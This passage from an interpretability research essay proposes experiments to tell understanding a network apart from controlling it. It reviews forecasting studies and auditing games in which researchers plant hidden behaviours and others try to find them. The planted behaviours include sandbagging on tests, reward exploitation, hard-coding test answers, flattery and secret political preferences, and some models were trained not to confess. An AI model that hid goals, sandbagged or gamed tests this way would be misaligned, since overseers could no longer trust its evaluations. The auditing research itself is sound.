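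The forecaster, usually GPT-4, estimated how likely the model was to answer yes to a new question. It first read ten similar questions with the model's answers and an explanation of each answer. Two kinds of explanation used the model's internals. One listed the words that received the most attention, and the other used integrated gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to the answer. The other two kinds were the model's own written reasoning and a similar question that the model had answered differently. The table shows the average error, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect forecast.

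| Explanation given to the forecaster | Model with 3 billion weights | Model with 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Similar question, different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Model's written reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

None of the explanations reliably improved the forecasts. GPT-4 might have been unable to use even a good explanation, so Mills and colleagues also gave it explanations of an artificial model that added up five weighted inputs. A rough description of the weights reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation, at least for a simple rule.

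Ten people, who each worked for 40 hours, also forecast answers to some of the questions. The explanations gave them no clear overall benefit either, although some explanations helped with hiring decisions.

These results count against four fairly weak kinds of explanation. A list of important words, for example, is far less informative than a causal model of a task. The study also included neither a sham account nor a test of control. The newer tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested produce much richer descriptions of activations, but these descriptions didn't improve forecasts either.

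Karvonen and colleagues let their forecasters read activations but not change them. Steering or patching the model would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to forecast. But this rule excludes some of the best evidence about a network's mechanism. Design 1 could allow steering and patching on familiar inputs, if they end before the third party draws the shift.

### Auditing games

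In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another group tries to discover it. In a 2025 game organised by Samuel Marks and other researchers, the model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on tests. The auditors did not know which models were sandbagging or how another team had trained them. They were also not allowed to use comparisons between the suspect models as evidence, because the training might have made those models artificially similar. The auditors could not identify the sandbagging models from their outputs alone.

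A human team can't replay a game once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model as the auditor, which allowed many more trials. They trained 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, into copies of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They instilled each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The auditor could chat with a model and use one other tool, then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. It did this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

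The auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals, by having a helper model write many varied passages for the audited model to continue. Tools that used internals helped with some models but never matched the best tools that used only outputs. For example, the auditor discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoder features, and 15 with each of two outputs-only tools.

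Sometimes a tool revealed the right information but the auditor failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A poor score can therefore result from the auditor's mistakes as well as from flaws in the information the tool provides.

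These games mostly measure discovery, which is closer to understanding than to control. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) also measures control. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two language models, including one to promote an invented dessert brand. They trained sparse autoencoders to find features connected with each objective, then suppressed those features. This reduced the objectives' average expression from 1.000 to 0.000, so in this setting knowledge of the internals did give control.

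Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find and remove. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning often leaves a concept in the activations that nothing in the prompt explains, so an auditor can look for the concept that doesn't fit. The behaviours in their own study arose naturally, and an ordinary feature of the prompt usually caused them. They think this difference may explain why similar tools succeeded in auditing games but failed in their forecasting test.

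### Design 2: equal accuracy, different known rules

Researchers can properly check an explanation of a network only if they know how the network works. In the second design, they therefore build networks that each follow one of two known rules but are equally accurate on familiar inputs. Analysts examine each network's internals, say which rule it follows, and then try to make it follow the other rule. A control group sees only the networks' outputs on familiar inputs. Those outputs are the same under both rules, so this group can only guess. If it does better than chance, something other than the rule must be revealing the answer.

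The result would count against a distinction between understanding and control if analysts who named the right rule could nearly always switch the network to the other one, while analysts who named the wrong rule nearly always failed. If many analysts could name the rule but not switch the network, or switch the network but not name the rule, the result would show that understanding and control are distinct.

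The bracket networks that Li and colleagues trained come close to this design, but the researchers inferred each network's rule from its behaviour on new strings, and different mechanisms can sometimes produce the same behaviour. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares a network of four noisy units that feed back into one another with a network whose units form a one-way chain. When the output is read after a certain delay, every input produces the same outputs with the same probabilities in both networks, so no number of such trials could tell the two apart. Someone could therefore forecast both networks equally well while holding a false account of one of them. Researchers using this design must compare each account with the known mechanism as well as test its forecasts.

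The edits to randomly chosen attention heads showed that successful control has the same weakness when used as evidence of understanding. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) recommends checking explanations of a network against an independent reference, such as a program compiled into the network's weights. Researchers know a compiled network's mechanism exactly, but a method that reads it correctly may still fail on trained networks.

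The training data must also allow more than one interpretation. In the data that Lee and colleagues imagine, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so a neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Researchers who build the data themselves can save sentences about female doctors, or about men who are not doctors, for the test.

### Design 3: informed and uninformed teams

In the third design, teams try to repair the same network with the same labelled examples, computing budget and working hours. Informed teams receive a true account of the network's internals, while uninformed teams receive a sham one. All teams may use any method, including further training and changes to the prompt. The main measures are worst-group accuracy after a shift that no team has seen and any loss of accuracy on familiar inputs.

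Neither team should know the shortcut in advance, unlike the people who removed features from the biography classifier. All teams should also register predictions of the original network's outputs before they are allowed to run it on new inputs.

If the informed teams forecast better but did not repair better, this would be one half of a double dissociation. Researchers could look for the other half in the same experiment by also varying the number of labelled examples. The table shows how each group should compare with the top-left group if understanding and control are distinct.

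| Account | Few labelled examples | Many labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sham | Comparison group | Better repairs |
| True | Better forecasts | Better forecasts and better repairs |

Evidence against a distinction between understanding and control would be that the true account improved both forecasts and repairs, and that the largest improvements in both occurred in the same networks. Varying the number of labelled examples would also test whether an account helps mainly when labels are scarce, as results from the biography classifier suggested.

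Each team's work on one network counts as one observation in the sample-size calculation, however many test images the researchers use to score it. Using enough human teams would be expensive. Language-model agents could replace them, as in *AuditBench*, but repeated runs on the same network would still not be independent observations.

### Design 4: equal robustness, different legibility

The fourth design changes the network instead of the information people receive. Researchers pair networks that are equally robust but differ in legibility, meaning how easily a person can read their internals. One could be trained to be sparse, and the other could be an ordinary network that is equally accurate before and after several shifts. People with the same tools then forecast both networks' behaviour and edit them, with the ordinary network as the control condition. To avoid circularity, a separate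 group should rate legibility, perhaps by timing how long it takes to find a variable whose location the researchers know.

If legible networks were easier to forecast but no easier to change, this would support a distinction between understanding and control. If they were easier both to forecast and to change, and the pairs of networks with the largest gain in forecasting also had the largest gain in control, this would count against the distinction.

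Matching the networks can create a false difference between them. Suppose legible networks are usually less robust than ordinary ones. To find matches, researchers would have to pick legible networks that did unusually well on the chosen shifts, some of them by luck. These legible networks would then tend to do worse than their matches on a new shift. Researchers should therefore match networks on one set of shifts and confirm the match on another.

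Sparsity could also make a network easier to change even if nobody can read it, because each part may have a larger effect. The researchers can test this by applying random edits to both networks. If random edits also have larger effects in the sparse network, at least part of the gain in control does not come from legibility.

### Misleading results

If an explanation states what the network will output, forecasters can copy the answer without learning anything about the mechanism. Mills and colleagues prevented this by giving explanations only for questions other than the one to be forecast. They also avoided questions with objectively correct answers, because a good explanation of calculus would help someone forecast the answers of a model that is usually right about calculus, even if the explanation contained nothing about the model.

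The same problem arises, less obviously, with repairs. An account that ends with "the network relies on gender, which is irrelevant here" combines a fact about the network with a judgement about the task. The uninformed team should therefore also receive the judgement, but not the details of the internals. If that team then does equally well, the judgement was enough to make the repair.

The choice of shift can favour a method too, because someone who has read the account can pick a shift on which it happens to hold. A third party should therefore draw the shift. The choice of networks can have the same effect. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the behaviours they were meant to acquire. When these models had only the simpler training against confession, tools that used internals raised the auditor's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger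 training, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 percentage points, so a study of only the first kind of model would have made interpretability look helpful.

Using a weak baseline is probably the easiest mistake to make. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which a tool that describes activations in words had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool's suggestions were correct, but these cases don't show that looking inside the model was necessary.

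The outputs-only group should therefore have the best methods available for studying behaviour, and as much time and computing power as the group that sees the internals. Records of past behaviour can be very informative. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of edits to a prompt, a model trained on a second model's results predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model itself did.
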